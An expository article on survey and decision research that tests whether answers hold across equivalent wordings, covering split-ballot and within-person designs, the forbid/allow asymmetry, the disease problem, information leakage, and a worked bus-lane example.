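# Asking the Same Question Under Several Framings to Test Whether the Answer Holds

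## What it means for an answer to survive a change of wording

The wording of a question can affect the answers people give. A common check is to ask the same question in two or more ways and compare the results. Survey researchers, psychologists and economists all use versions of this check. One of the best-known early examples is a test of two questions about free speech that Donald Rugg published in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1941. Interviewers asked a randomly chosen half of a sample of Americans, "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" They asked the other half, "Do you think the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy?"

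If a country does not allow a speech, it forbids it, so a "no" to the first question should mean the same as a "yes" to the second. But 75 percent would "not allow" the speeches and only 54 percent would "forbid" them, according to *Forbid Or Allow?*, a column Frankovic wrote as director of surveys at CBS News. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, a research article on the same pair of verbs, gives identical figures.

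Because the halves were random, they should have held about the same mix of opinions before the survey, so apart from chance differences between them, the 21-point gap must come from the verb. An editor could have reported that three in four Americans opposed such speeches after seeing only the first figure, or that the country was close to evenly split after seeing only the second. Macmillan's textbook figure *It Depends How You Ask* quotes Rugg's own explanation, that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties "more apparent". Later researchers have questioned whether the verbs are exact opposites.

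Asking whether the law should "forbid" something often gets a different result from asking whether it should "allow" it, but the verbs alone don't predict which topics will show a gap. In New Zealand in 1989, 13 percent agreed that the law should allow public speeches promoting racism, while 31 percent disagreed that the law should forbid them. That year the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, asked about marriages between Black and white people, and 19 percent said the law should forbid them while 32 percent said it should not allow them. When the same survey asked about a speech by an "admitted communist", the figures were 34 and 35 percent, no real difference. Frankovic, who collected these cases, regards double-digit gaps as the exception.

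### Framings and the ways to compare them

A *framing* is one way of wording or presenting a question whose subject stays the same. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) use the similar term "decision frame" for the decision-maker's own conception of the options, the outcomes and how the two are connected. That conception depends partly on how the problem is formulated and partly on the person's norms and habits. A researcher therefore controls the framing but has much less control over how the respondent interprets it.

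Two framings are *equivalent* when they describe the same options and the same facts, so that a person with a settled preference should answer both alike. Plenty of rewordings fail this test. During the Iraq war, CBS News and *The New York Times* asked random halves of their samples whether the war had been worth its costs. For one half the thing gained was "the result of the war", for the other it was "removing Saddam Hussein from power". Early on, more people called the war worth the cost in the second version. That is a real wording effect, but no one who produced it need have been inconsistent, since a person can value the fall of a dictator and still think badly of everything else that followed. (In later polls the gap shrank to little or nothing.)

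An answer shows *invariance* if it does not change across equivalent framings. The opposite is a *framing effect*, a systematic difference in answers that the framing causes, beyond chance variation.

Researchers have a few standard ways to look for one. In Rugg's design, a *split ballot*, the researcher divides respondents at random, for example by coin toss, and gives each group a different framing. *Frame rotation* means cycling through the framings, or through the orders in which the options appear, so that each is used equally often. A researcher can rotate across people, by alternating two wordings from one respondent to the next, or across repeated questions to the same person. In a *within-person design*, the same respondent answers more than one framing. Only this design lets a researcher see whether an individual gives two different answers, but people remember what they said a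 few minutes ago and may want to stick to it, an influence survey methodologists call *carry-over*.

### Invariance as a requirement of rational choice

Rugg's result is a problem for pollsters. Forty years later, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that results like it are also a problem for the theory of rational choice. Their main example is now the standard one for framing effects.

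Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease outbreak expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs for responding to it. One group read descriptions of the programs' outcomes in terms of lives saved, and a second group read the same outcomes described in terms of deaths.

| Wording | The certain program | The gamble |
|---|---|---|
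| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved: 72% chose it | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that none are: 28% |
| Lives lost (155 people) | 400 people will die: 22% chose it | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die: 78% |

With 600 lives at stake, saving 200 for certain is the same outcome as losing 400 for certain. The two gambles are also equivalent, and each saves 200 people on average, as the certain program does. Yet support for the certain program fell by 50 points when the outcomes were described as deaths instead of lives saved. The majority changed sides, whereas in Rugg's case most people opposed the speeches under either verb and only the size of the majority changed. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. Their explanation is that people tend to play safe when they think of outcomes as gains and take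 risks when they think of them as losses, and that the wording determines which way they think of them.

Different people answered the two versions, so the experiment doesn't show any individual contradicting themselves. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of such people (72 minus 22 percent) would choose the certain program under the first wording and the gamble under the second. The share whose choice depends on the wording could be larger, because people who shift in opposite directions cancel out when a researcher compares only the totals for two groups, as the survey methodologist Krosnick (2010) points out in *Experiments for Evaluating Survey Questions*.

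What exactly did the students do wrong, if anything? Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, answer by listing four assumptions beneath expected utility theory, the standard account on which a rational person weights the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total:

- Cancellation: ignore any circumstance in which all the options turn out the same.
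- Transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.
- Dominance: if one option is better in some circumstance and at least as good in every other, take it.
- Invariance: "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference."

The order runs from the most disputed to the least. Many theorists had given up cancellation, and some had given up transitivity, to fit what people do. But everyone accepted invariance, which was so basic that most theories left it unstated. A theorist who describes a gamble as a set of outcomes with probabilities has already assumed that the wording makes no difference.

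Another reason to want answers that survive rewording is that people whose answers don't can end up choosing a worse option. In the 1981 paper, 150 people faced two decisions at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. Seventy-three percent picked the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. Only 3 percent picked the reverse combination, which gives a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, and so is $10 better whatever happens. Another 86 people were shown the combined odds, and all of them chose the better option. Most people in the first group had therefore chosen a combination that hardly anyone would defend after seeing the arithmetic,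 and only the presentation had kept them from seeing it.

Expertise doesn't seem to offer much protection either. Tversky and Kahneman also discuss an experiment by McNeil and colleagues (1982), who gave people statistics on two treatments for lung cancer. In one version, 90 of 100 surgery patients live through the operation and its aftermath; in the other, 10 of 100 die. No one dies during radiation therapy, but surgery has better results over five years. Radiation was chosen by 18 percent of those who read survival figures and 44 percent of those who read mortality figures. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic patients.

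In the 1986 paper, two descriptions count as the same problem if the decision-maker, on reflection, would regard them as the same. This matters for anyone using invariance as a test, because the researcher can only guess what the respondent would decide. For the disease problem the guess looks safe, since the subtraction is easy to check. It is much less safe for Rugg's verbs. Someone could think the matter over calmly and still hold that a government that forbids a speech does something harsher than one that merely declines to allow it. That person could answer "no" to both questions without breaking any rule of rational choice.

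### Varying the wording on purpose

A neutral wording is hard to find. "Forbid" is a strong negative, "allow" may suggest approval as well as permission, and a third verb would have its own connotations. The disease problem could be restated to give both the number saved and the number who die, but one of the two would still have to come first.

The alternative is to vary the question's wording deliberately and compare the answers. Tversky and Kahneman liken framings to viewpoints on a landscape, where which of two neighboring mountains looks taller should not depend on where the viewer stands. If the answer stays the same under a second wording, the first wording probably did not cause it. If the answer changes, at least one of the wordings was misleading, but the comparison does not yet show which.

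Krosnick argues that if an answer is an accurate self-description, it should be the same whichever answer choice comes first, so the less the order matters, the more valid the question appears to be. When the answers do change, a researcher needs outside evidence to tell which wording is better. Krosnick gives the example of two questions about life satisfaction. If there is good reason to think that people who earn more are happier on average, the question whose answers correlate more strongly with income probably measures satisfaction with less error.

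Survey researchers took some time to see wording effects as useful. Early split ballots were mostly attempts to repair a questionnaire. In *The Advent of Survey Experiments in Politics and International Relations*, Thomas (2022) describes one that Hadley Cantril and S. S. Wilks reported in 1940. Fewer people had no answer to questions about an event when the questions named a popular politician connected with it. By the 1970s Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser were repeating the forbid and allow questions as experiments in their own right, and they collected that work in a 1981 book. The General Social Survey adopted a split-ballot design in 1988, which lets its staff routinely compare answers across versions of the questionnaire.

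Pollsters have also used the method to settle arguments about the news. In August 1998, after President Bill Clinton's admission about his relationship with Monica Lewinsky, a Gallup poll seemed to show the public turning against him. Gallup had introduced the question with new words, "Thinking about Bill Clinton as a person". The next day, according to CBS News, it gave the old version to a random half of a sample and the new version to the other half. The old version showed no great change in opinion, so most of the apparent drop had come from the new introduction.

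Since then, survey experiments have become a common tool in political science. Thomas counted 10 social science publications that mention them for 1990, 73 for 2010 and 1,836 for 2021. But many of these studies have a different purpose from Rugg's. A researcher who describes a corrupt mayor to two groups and varies the accuser's credibility is changing the facts, and wants the answers to differ. A test of invariance keeps the facts fixed, so a difference warns the researcher that the answer may depend on the wording.

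An answer can change with the wording for at least four reasons. The first is *response noise*. People sometimes answer the same question differently even when it is repeated word for word, and this may explain some of the difference. Second, the respondent may misunderstand the question, for example by losing track of a negative and saying "yes" while meaning "no". Third, the wordings may carry different information. A patient whose doctor chooses to say that 90 in 100 survive could reasonably take the phrase as a hint in favor of surgery. Fourth, the respondent may have had no view before being asked and formed one from the wording.

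## Writing several framings of one question

The writer of a set of framings has to change the wording that might influence the answer, then check that nothing else has changed. The checking is harder, and researchers still disagree about whether anything else changed in some of the best-known pairs.

Most framings vary one of five features. Suppose a town is deciding whether to open its library on Sundays.

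| Feature | One version | Another version | What a gap may expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity | Should the library open on Sundays? | Should the library stay closed on Sundays? | A habit of saying yes, or a reaction to one of the verbs |
| Gain or loss | The library would be open 300 days a year | The library would be closed 65 days a year | A response to the good or bad side of the same number |
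| Order of options | Open, or stay closed? | Stay closed, or open? | A pull toward whichever option comes first or last |
| Default | A form with "open" already ticked | A form with "closed" already ticked | Reluctance to change a setting |
| Agree/disagree or two sides | "The library should open on Sundays." Agree or disagree? | Should the library open on Sundays or stay closed? | Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content |

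Acquiescence can be strong. The psychologist Douglas Jackson took a questionnaire on authoritarian attitudes, wrote a second version that reversed the meaning of every statement, and gave both to the same people. People who agreed more with one version also tended to agree more with the other, whereas consistent answers would have produced the opposite pattern.

Spelling out both sides of a question doesn't always change the answers, though. In *Web survey experiments on fully balanced, minimally balanced and unbalanced rating scales*, Liu and Cho (2016) randomly gave web respondents one of four versions of each question. For example, the most one-sided version of one question asked whether the country was heading in the right direction, and the fullest asked whether it was heading in the right direction or the wrong one. Only one of 16 questions showed a significant difference, about what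 chance would produce. Liu and Cho had expected this, because web respondents see both answer options on the screen however the question is worded.

### When a rewording asks something else

Pew Research Center's *‘Good jobs’ vs. ‘jobs’* describes a January 2019 survey in which researchers asked a random half of the sample about the availability of "jobs" in their area and the other half about "good jobs". Sixty percent said plenty of jobs were available, and 48 percent said plenty of good jobs were. The 12-point gap measures what people think of the jobs, not a framing effect. A person who lives near a warehouse that hires at the minimum wage can correctly answer yes to one question and no to the other.

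Adding an answer option is a less obvious way to alter a question. It gives people a different choice to make, even if every word of the question stays the same. When Pew Research Center asked whether President Trump or Democratic congressional leaders should take the lead in solving the country's problems, 54 percent of the respondents who also saw the option "both" chose it.

The General Social Survey has a more famous pair. Its interviewers ask whether the country is spending too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems, and they have used two names for some of them. Smith and Son (2019), in *Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-2018*, give the share of Americans who answered "too little" in 2018:

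| One name | Too little | Another name | Too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 23.6% | Assistance to the poor | 73.2% |
| Assistance to big cities | 21.7% | Solving the problems of the big cities | 54.7% |
| Law enforcement | 54.0% | Halting the rising crime rate | 69.3% |
| Assistance to Blacks | 48.5% | Improving the condition of Blacks | 56.9% |
| Drug rehabilitation | 65.6% | Dealing with drug addiction | 70.7% |

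Three times as many people wanted more spending on "assistance to the poor" as on "welfare". AP-NORC (2020) reports that in 2014, 49 percent said the country spent too much on welfare, while 12 percent said it spent too much on assistance to the poor.

These are probably not two framings of one question. Smith and Son write that people like the idea of the government helping people with low incomes, but that many consider welfare a failed program. Someone with both opinions should want less welfare and more help for the poor. The same goes for the other pairs, where one name describes a result and the other describes only a service or a payment. For example, a person can want crime to fall but doubt that more money for police will reduce it.

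The welfare gap is also steady. In every survey from 1984 to 2018 it was between 39 and 50 points, even as support under both names fell in the mid-1990s and later recovered. A survey using only one of the names could have tracked the trend, but it could not have shown how many Americans wanted to spend more on poor people.

A later test casts doubt on the idea that the word "welfare" explains the whole gap. For *Government Welfare* (2024), YouGov asked 1,110 adult US citizens about government support for several dozen groups, such as students, refugees and the unemployed. Half read "welfare" and half read "assistance", and YouGov found no significant difference between their answers. Both halves knew who would get the money. In the General Social Survey, one wording mentions the poor and the other doesn't say who the recipients are, so part of the gap may come from whom people picture. When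 two framings differ in more than one way, you can't tell from the answers which difference mattered.

Journalists and pollsters still treat such pairs as one question. Morris (2026), in *How you word a poll question can have a large impact*, reports that 45 percent of American adults supported "amnesty" for people who had entered the country illegally, while 76 percent supported a "path to citizenship" for undocumented immigrants. Morris attributes the whole difference to wording, but the second question covered only immigrants who had lived in the country for at least ten years, paid taxes and passed a background check. Someone who wants legal status only for that group would answer no to the first question and yes to the second without contradiction.

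A quick way to catch such cases is to imagine a careful person who answers the two versions differently, and ask what reason that person could give. A reason like "these are worse jobs" means the versions differ in substance. If the only reason is that one version sounded nicer, the pair may be equivalent.

### The objection that wordings leak information

Some psychologists argue that even pairs that pass this test can fail, because the two wordings may still give respondents different information. In *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie point out that a respondent receives a sentence somebody chose to say, and that the choice can itself be evidence. They call this *information leakage*. A doctor who says that 80 percent of patients survive may pick those words because 80 percent is unusually good. A patient who notices this learns something the sentence doesn't literally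 state.

The argument has a short formal version. Let C be some fact that matters to the decision, such as that the treatment does better than most. Suppose speakers are more likely to use wording A when C is true than when it is false:

P(A | C) > P(A | not C)

If A and B are the only two wordings, it follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, that

P(C | A) > P(C | B)

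So a rational listener should find C more likely after hearing A than after hearing B, even if A and B are logically equivalent. Sher and McKenzie conclude that the standard should be information equivalence rather than logical equivalence. Two wordings are *information equivalent* when a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from the speaker's use of one rather than the other.

One experiment tested whether speakers choose their words this way. People rolled a six-sided die six times and described the result. Some had a die with five black sides and one white, and others had the reverse. When black and white each came up three times, 83 percent of people for whom black was the rare color said that black had come up three times out of six, compared with 36 percent of those for whom it was the common color. People tend to mention whatever is more plentiful than they expected. A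 listener who knew these rates and thought the two dice equally likely should put the chance that black was the rare color at about 70 percent after hearing the result in terms of black, and at about 21 percent after hearing it in terms of white.

Listeners pick up on such habits, apparently without knowing it. Sher and McKenzie gave people a full glass of water and an empty one, and asked them to pour water from one into the other and then put "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. Both glasses now held the same amount, but people more often chose the one that had started full when asked for a half-empty one. Wording can also give away an opinion. In another of their experiments, people were more likely to mention a research team's success rate, and not its failure rate, if they had read that the team was brilliant than if they had read that it was hopeless, even though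 the numbers were the same for both teams.

These results leave open whether the inferences cause framing effects or only accompany them. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) studied the steps separately in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*. Students imagined recruiting for a college basketball team and rated a player's value to the team from 0 to 10. The average rating was 4.93 among those who read that he had made 40 percent of his shots and 3.42 among those who read that he had missed 60 percent, a typical framing effect.

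A second group of students read the same descriptions but estimated how a typical high-school player shoots. Those who read "made" guessed that typical players make 42 percent of their shots, while the guesses of those who read "missed" implied 49 percent. Each student in a third group was given one of these guesses as background, along with the player's full record of 40 percent made and 60 percent missed. Students given a guess from a "made" reader rated the player at 5.50, and those given a guess from a "missed" reader rated him at 4.46. Nobody in the third group had seen a one-sided description, so the estimate of a typical player was enough to produce the effect.

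If that explanation is right, people who already know the standard should be harder to sway. Leong and colleagues tested this with 364 people, using a free-throw question and a quiz on professional basketball. In their model, the gap between "made" and "missed" was 2.27 points for people who got every quiz question wrong and 0.56 for people who got every one right. On a medical question, where knowing basketball doesn't help, the gap stayed near 2.4 at every quiz score. However, in an unplanned breakdown by sex, the gap on the basketball question shrank with knowledge only among women, while men showed no framing effect on that question at any level of knowledge.

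A rival explanation is that "lean" meat and "made" shots simply have pleasant associations. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that such accounts neglect what listeners infer from a speaker's words. The basketball results favor inference, since it is hard to see why a pleasant association would fade when people know typical scores, but they don't rule out that both contribute.

The leakage argument changes what a gap between framings means to a survey writer more than what to do about it. A respondent who takes a hint from the wording may be reasoning well, but the survey writer wanted the respondent's own opinion and partly got a reaction to an unintended hint. In an experiment, the wording is chosen at random, so the hint isn't true, but the respondent has no way of knowing that.

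### Does "200 people will be saved" mean "at least 200"?

The leakage argument works best for single proportions, such as survival rates. It is much weaker for the disease problem, in which people choose between a certain program and a gamble. Sher and McKenzie found one suggestive result when they showed people full descriptions of both programs, asked which they preferred, and had them describe the programs to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain program, 81 percent described that program by the number saved, compared with 48 percent of those who preferred the gamble. But almost everyone mentioned both the saved and the dead when describing the gamble, whereas the classic experiment describes both programs as gains or both as losses. In a later review, *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) say that nobody has shown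 that this joint wording leaks anything favoring one program, so the question is still open.

David Mandel made a different objection to the disease problem. "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be, just as a person who says "I have 20 dollars" may have 25. "400 people will die" can mean that at least 400 will. On that reading, the certain program is better in the first version than in the second, and people who switch are responding to different facts.

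Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly". Data Colada, a blog about research methods, reported in 2013 that the original wording gave the usual result, with 58 percent choosing the certain program when the description mentioned lives saved and 26 percent when it mentioned deaths. With "exactly", the figures were 59 and 43 percent, half the original gap. In another of Mandel's experiments, the effect appeared among participants who took the numbers to mean "at least" but not among those who took them as exact. Anton Kühberger had earlier removed the effect by completing the description of the certain program, for example "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved".

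The replies to Mandel are fairly strong. Data Colada describes a larger replication in which the effect remained strong even with the word "exactly" included. McKenzie and colleagues have every reason to welcome an explanation that makes respondents look sensible, but they doubt that reading the numbers as "at least" explains much of the effect. Similar effects occur with gambles for money, and hardly anyone hears an offer of a fixed sum as an offer of that sum or more.

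DeKay (2024) wrote nine descriptions of the options in terms of gains and nine in terms of losses, some more complete than others. Many pairs that gave people matching information still produced a significant framing effect. Incomplete descriptions therefore account for some of the effect in the disease problem, but it would be a mistake to assume they account for all of it.

### Forbid and allow, revisited

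In *Not Forbidding Isn't Allowing* (1986), Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz traced the gap between Rugg's two verbs, "forbid" and "allow", mainly to people with no strong view of the topic. Such people tend to say no to either question. They think about what the ban or permission they are asked about would do, and less about what would follow if the government did neither. That may be why some topics show a gap and others don't, since few people would say no to both questions on a topic where most have firm opinions.

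The linguist Bregje Holleman, who published a book on the asymmetry in 2000, concluded that the two questions measure the same underlying attitude. The answers differ because it takes a stronger opinion to say yes to either verb than to say no. If so, a researcher could use either verb to find out whether older people are more tolerant than younger ones, provided everyone gets the same verb. But the choice of verb will change the measured share of the public that opposes a speech, since people in the middle will be counted as opposed with one verb and not with the other.

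Liu and Cho included a question on whether gay people should be allowed to speak. Between 94 and 96 percent said yes in each of their four versions. All four used the same verb, so the similar results suggest that adding "or not" is a much smaller change than replacing "allow" with "forbid". However, with agreement that high, no wording could have made much difference.

### Making framings equivalent

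These disputes suggest some repairs that cost only a few words. The simplest is to state both complements, the number saved and the number who die. This removes the half-finished sentence that Kühberger and Mandel complained about, and it makes the writer's choice between the two numbers less conspicuous. It isn't perfectly neutral. In the basketball experiment, students who read the full record gave the player higher ratings overall than those who read half of it. (Researchers who put such questions to language models can state both probabilities in the same way.)

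The standard of comparison matters even when the description is complete. The third set of students all read the player's full record, yet their ratings still depended on which guess about typical players they had been given. So the writer should also tell everyone what is typical, for example, "The usual treatment cures 70 percent of patients." Respondents then have less reason to infer it from the wording. If a number could be read as a minimum, the writer can add "exactly."

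The last step is to have other people check the set, because the writer has already decided that the versions are the same and so is a poor judge. The judges should not know which version is the original or what result the researcher expects. Some can read the versions in pairs and say whether a sensible person could answer the two differently, and why. Others should read only one version each and guess what the writer thinks and what level is typical, much as the second set of students did. If the guesses differ between versions, readers are picking up different cues from the wordings. Including a plainly unequal pair, such as "jobs" and "good jobs", also helps to check whether the judges are paying attention.

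Respondents disagree about what counts as the same question, so perfect agreement is too much to expect. Tversky and Kahneman wanted to let respondents decide this, and believed that people who gave conflicting answers wished they had been consistent. McKenzie and colleagues point out that Tversky and Kahneman supported this belief only with anecdotes. Deborah Frisch (1993) asked people who had answered the two versions of the disease problem differently whether the versions should be treated the same. In one experiment 69 percent said yes, and in another 47 percent did.

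McKenzie and colleagues asked participants to rate how lean some ground beef was after reading that it was "85% lean" and again after reading that it was "15% fat", and 45 percent gave two different ratings. When participants saw the two descriptions side by side and could revise their ratings, only 15 percent did. They then read one argument that the wording should make no difference and another that a speaker's wording is informative, and 2 percent changed their ratings. Most of those who had given different ratings saw nothing wrong with doing so. A researcher can therefore report what share of judges considered the two versions in each pair the same, and give more weight to gaps between versions that nearly all judges considered the same.

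### How many framings to write

Sher and McKenzie note that any statement has infinitely many logical equivalents. A glass that is a quarter full is also three-quarters empty, and twice as full as a glass that is one-eighth full. No set of framings can cover them all, so testing an answer under four framings can show only that it holds under those four.

DeKay's experiment illustrates how much the selection matters. Its nine gain descriptions and nine loss descriptions make 81 possible pairs, and both the size and the direction of the framing effect depended on the pair. The pattern was the same in three samples, the largest with 1,697 people. A researcher who wrote only one of those pairs could have reported a large, small or reversed effect. In most of the pairs, the two descriptions did not give the same information, which is another reason to check equivalence first.

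A workable rule is to list the biases that seem likely for the question and write one variant for each. If each variant changes a single feature of a starting version, three suspected biases require four framings, and a difference between a variant's answer and the starting version's points to the feature responsible. Testing every combination of three features would take eight framings, and five features would take 32. The shorter list can't show whether two features have a different effect together than separately, but this limitation is usually acceptable. Having more than one person write the variants also helps, because one writer's versions tend to resemble each other.

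### A worked example

Suppose a city council wants to know what residents think of a planned bus lane, and a staff member drafts this question: "Do you support removing 200 downtown parking spaces for a bus lane?" The draft mentions only the loss of parking, leaves out how many spaces downtown has in total, and offers no alternative to the plan.

In the revised set, every version opens with the same facts. Downtown has 1,000 public parking spaces, and drivers use about 700 of them at the busiest hour. The council will vote once, either to adopt the plan or to leave the street as it is. One of four framings follows these facts.

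| Framing | What it changes | Equivalence check |
|---|---|---|
| A. "The plan would remove exactly 200 spaces and keep exactly 800. Should the council adopt the plan or leave the street as it is?" | Nothing (starting version) | The numbers add up to 1,000, and the question names both possible outcomes. |
| B. "The plan would keep exactly 800 spaces and remove exactly 200," followed by the question from A | Which number comes first | Passes: the facts and options are identical. |
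| C. The numbers as in A, then "Should the council leave the street as it is or adopt the plan?" | Order of the options | Passes: the options are identical. |
| D. The numbers as in A, then "Do you agree or disagree that the council should adopt the plan?" | Agree/disagree in place of two sides | Passes only if "disagree" means leaving the street as it is. |

Framing D needs the most careful check because someone who would like a smaller bus lane might disagree with the plan in D, yet prefer it to no bus lane in A. The opening facts rule out a smaller plan, but a hurried reader could miss that. The judges should therefore see D with its opening and say what they take "disagree" to mean.

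The figure of 700 spaces in use may persuade some people to support the plan. Because it appears in all four versions, it could raise support in each, but it can't by itself produce a gap between them. A and B both give the full numbers, so they test only whether the order matters. To find out how much "remove 200" alone would sway people, the researcher would have to drop the other number, and any gap could then come from what respondents infer from the omission.

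A fifth candidate, "Should the council speed up the buses by adopting the plan?", doesn't belong in the set. It adds a benefit missing from the other versions, so a resident who had doubted that the lane would speed up the buses would have good reason to change their answer.

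## Deciding who sees which framing

The council in the example must now decide which residents get which of its four framings of the bus-lane question. It could give each resident one framing, give each resident several, or put two framings into a single question. This choice can change the result. In one study, the same two framings produced a gap of 32 points between different people's answers, but only 14 points between each person's own two answers.

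### One framing per person

The simplest arrangement is a split ballot, in which each respondent sees only one framing. Answers to one framing therefore can't influence answers to another, and the difference between the groups estimates how much the framing changes the overall result.

It does not show how many people the framing moves. Suppose 60 percent of residents back the bus lane under framing B, which begins with the 800 parking spaces the plan would keep, and 35 percent back it under framing A, which begins with the 200 it would remove. The obvious reading is that the order of the numbers changed the answers of 25 percent of residents. But some people may react the other way. A resident who takes "keep exactly 800" for a sales pitch could oppose the plan in B and support it in A, where the cost comes first. Three very different towns would produce the same two totals:

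| Residents who would say | Town 1 | Town 2 | Town 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to both framings | 35% | 20% | 0% |
| No to both framings | 40% | 25% | 5% |
| Yes only to B | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| Yes only to A | 0% | 15% | 35% |
| Share who would switch | 25% | 55% | 95% |

Write b for the share who say yes only to B, and a for the share who say yes only to A. Then

gap = b − a

share who switch = b + a = gap + 2a

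The totals cap a at 35 percent, because people who say yes only to A belong both to the 35 percent who accept the plan in A and to the 40 percent who reject it in B. The share who switch is therefore between 25 and 95 percent. A *consistent respondent* is someone who would give the same answer under every framing in the comparison. In this example, consistent respondents could make up between 5 and 75 percent of the town.

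In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, where the gap was 50 points, the same arithmetic implies that the wording would change the answers of between 50 and 94 percent of respondents. The top of that range is hard to believe, but a split ballot can't rule it out. A gap of zero also doesn't show that the wording affected nobody, since equal numbers may have switched in each direction.

Ratings bring another problem, because each group may judge by a different standard. Michael Birnbaum had one group rate how large the number 9 is and another group rate 221, and 9 received the higher ratings. Lambdin and Shaffer (2009), in *Are within-subjects designs transparent?*, give Birnbaum's explanation that 9 brings other single-digit numbers to mind and 221 brings other three-digit numbers. A person who rated both would be unlikely to rate 9 as larger.

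### How many moral judgments does a framing change?

Moral philosophers have argued over this difference between the net shift and the number of people who switch. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong held that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to accept without supporting reasons. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replied that Sinnott-Armstrong had only assumed that a given judgment is highly likely to depend on the framing, and that showing framings have some effect isn't enough to establish this.

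Demaree-Cotton, who counts the order of cases as a framing, estimated the chance that framing determines a person's judgment from the gap between groups. In one experiment by Haidt and Baron, people judged a man who lies about a defect in the car he is selling. One group read first about a buyer who was a stranger and last about a buyer who was a friend, and another group read the cases in reverse. In the first group, 88 percent judged the lie to the friend worse than the lie to the stranger, compared with 66 percent in the second. On Demaree-Cotton's reading, there was a 22 percent chance that the order determined a person's judgment and a 78 percent chance that it made no difference. Across the experiments that found a significant effect, the average chance of no difference was 80 percent. Demaree-Cotton thinks that is probably reliable enough to give an intuition some initial justification.

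This calculation assumes that everyone who switches does so in the same direction, as Demaree-Cotton's explanation of the method makes clear. If some people switch the other way, the gap is only the minimum share of judgments that depend on the framing, and at most 80 percent of judgments are stable. In the car experiment, the share that depended on the order could be anywhere from 22 to 46 percent, a fairly narrow range because nearly everyone in one group agreed. In an experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues, with 25 people in each group, 32 percent of one group and 68 percent of the other thought that a man should not divert a runaway trolley, which gives a range of 36 to 100 percent.

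McDonald, Graves and colleagues similarly object in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (2021) that a gap between two groups does not measure how likely a randomly chosen person's judgment is to depend on the framing. They analyzed 146 experiments that described the same outcomes either positively or negatively. When different people read the two versions, the average effect was half a standard deviation. It fell to 0.22 standard deviations after correcting for journals' tendency to publish larger effects.

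That is an average for a population, so it doesn't show whether everyone shifts a little or a few people shift a lot. Demaree-Cotton had raised the same doubt. A 20 percent average could mean each person's judgments depend on framing a fifth of the time, or that a fifth of people follow the framing every time.

To tell these apart, a researcher has to show the same people more than one framing. McDonald and colleagues found 19 articles that did this and 86 that used separate groups. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested four types of moral framing effect this way. They concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments, which is a narrower claim than Sinnott-Armstrong's earlier one about moral intuitions in general.

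Counting reversed judgments can miss part of a framing's effect. Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that a framing may change how strongly people hold a judgment without changing the judgment itself. That change would show up on a rating scale but not in answers to a yes/no question.

### Both framings in one sitting

The direct way to find out who switches answers is to ask everyone both versions. The researcher separates the versions with unrelated questions, randomizes which comes first, and counts how many people give each combination of answers. However, answering the first version can affect the answer to the second, and two experiments in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames* (LeBoeuf and Shafir, 2003) show how large this carry-over can be.

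LeBoeuf and Shafir tested whether people who think harder are less susceptible to framing. In their first study, 365 Princeton undergraduates answered problems from a set of seven, seeing each problem in only one framing. Some had to give reasons for their choices. All completed a questionnaire on *need for cognition*, the tendency to seek out and enjoy hard thinking. Every problem showed a framing effect. In the disease problem, 28 percent of those who read about lives saved chose the gamble, compared with 68 percent of those who read about deaths. Neither giving reasons nor a high need for cognition reliably reduced the effects. LeBoeuf and Shafir examined 28 statistical interactions and found one that was significant, in which the framing effect was larger among people who gave reasons.

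In the second study, 292 students answered both framings of the disease problem about 50 minutes apart, with other tasks in between. The programs had different names the second time, to make the repetition less obvious. Seventy-two percent chose the same program both times. Another 21 percent switched in the predicted direction, choosing the gamble only in the version about deaths, and 7 percent switched the other way, for a net shift of 14 points.

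The framing effect looks modest in those figures but larger in the students' first answers, which form an ordinary split ballot because each student had seen only one framing by then. Of the students who saw the lives-saved version first, 25 percent chose the gamble, compared with 57 percent of those who saw the lives-lost version first, a gap of 32 points.

Without carry-over, the two figures should have been about the same. Half of the answers to each framing came first and half came second, so the 14-point shift is the average of the gap among first answers and the gap among second answers. If the gap among first answers was 32 points, the gap among second answers must have been about minus 4, close to zero.

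That number is roughly halfway between two extremes. If the students had entirely forgotten their first answers, the second gap would have been about 32 points again. If they had all repeated their first choice, it would have been minus 32, because the students who read about deaths the second time had read about lives saved the first time. The new wording and the students' earlier choices therefore influenced the second answers about equally, in opposite directions.

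A second problem in the same study, a vote between two political candidates, gave a similar result. The two versions differed in which candidate stood for existing policy, so LeBoeuf and Shafir don't consider it a pure change of wording. The gap between versions was 16 points among first answers, but the net shift within persons was only about 5 points. In all, 38 percent of the students switched, and 16 percent of all students switched against the prediction. A split ballot would have missed most of this movement, though some of it was probably response noise.

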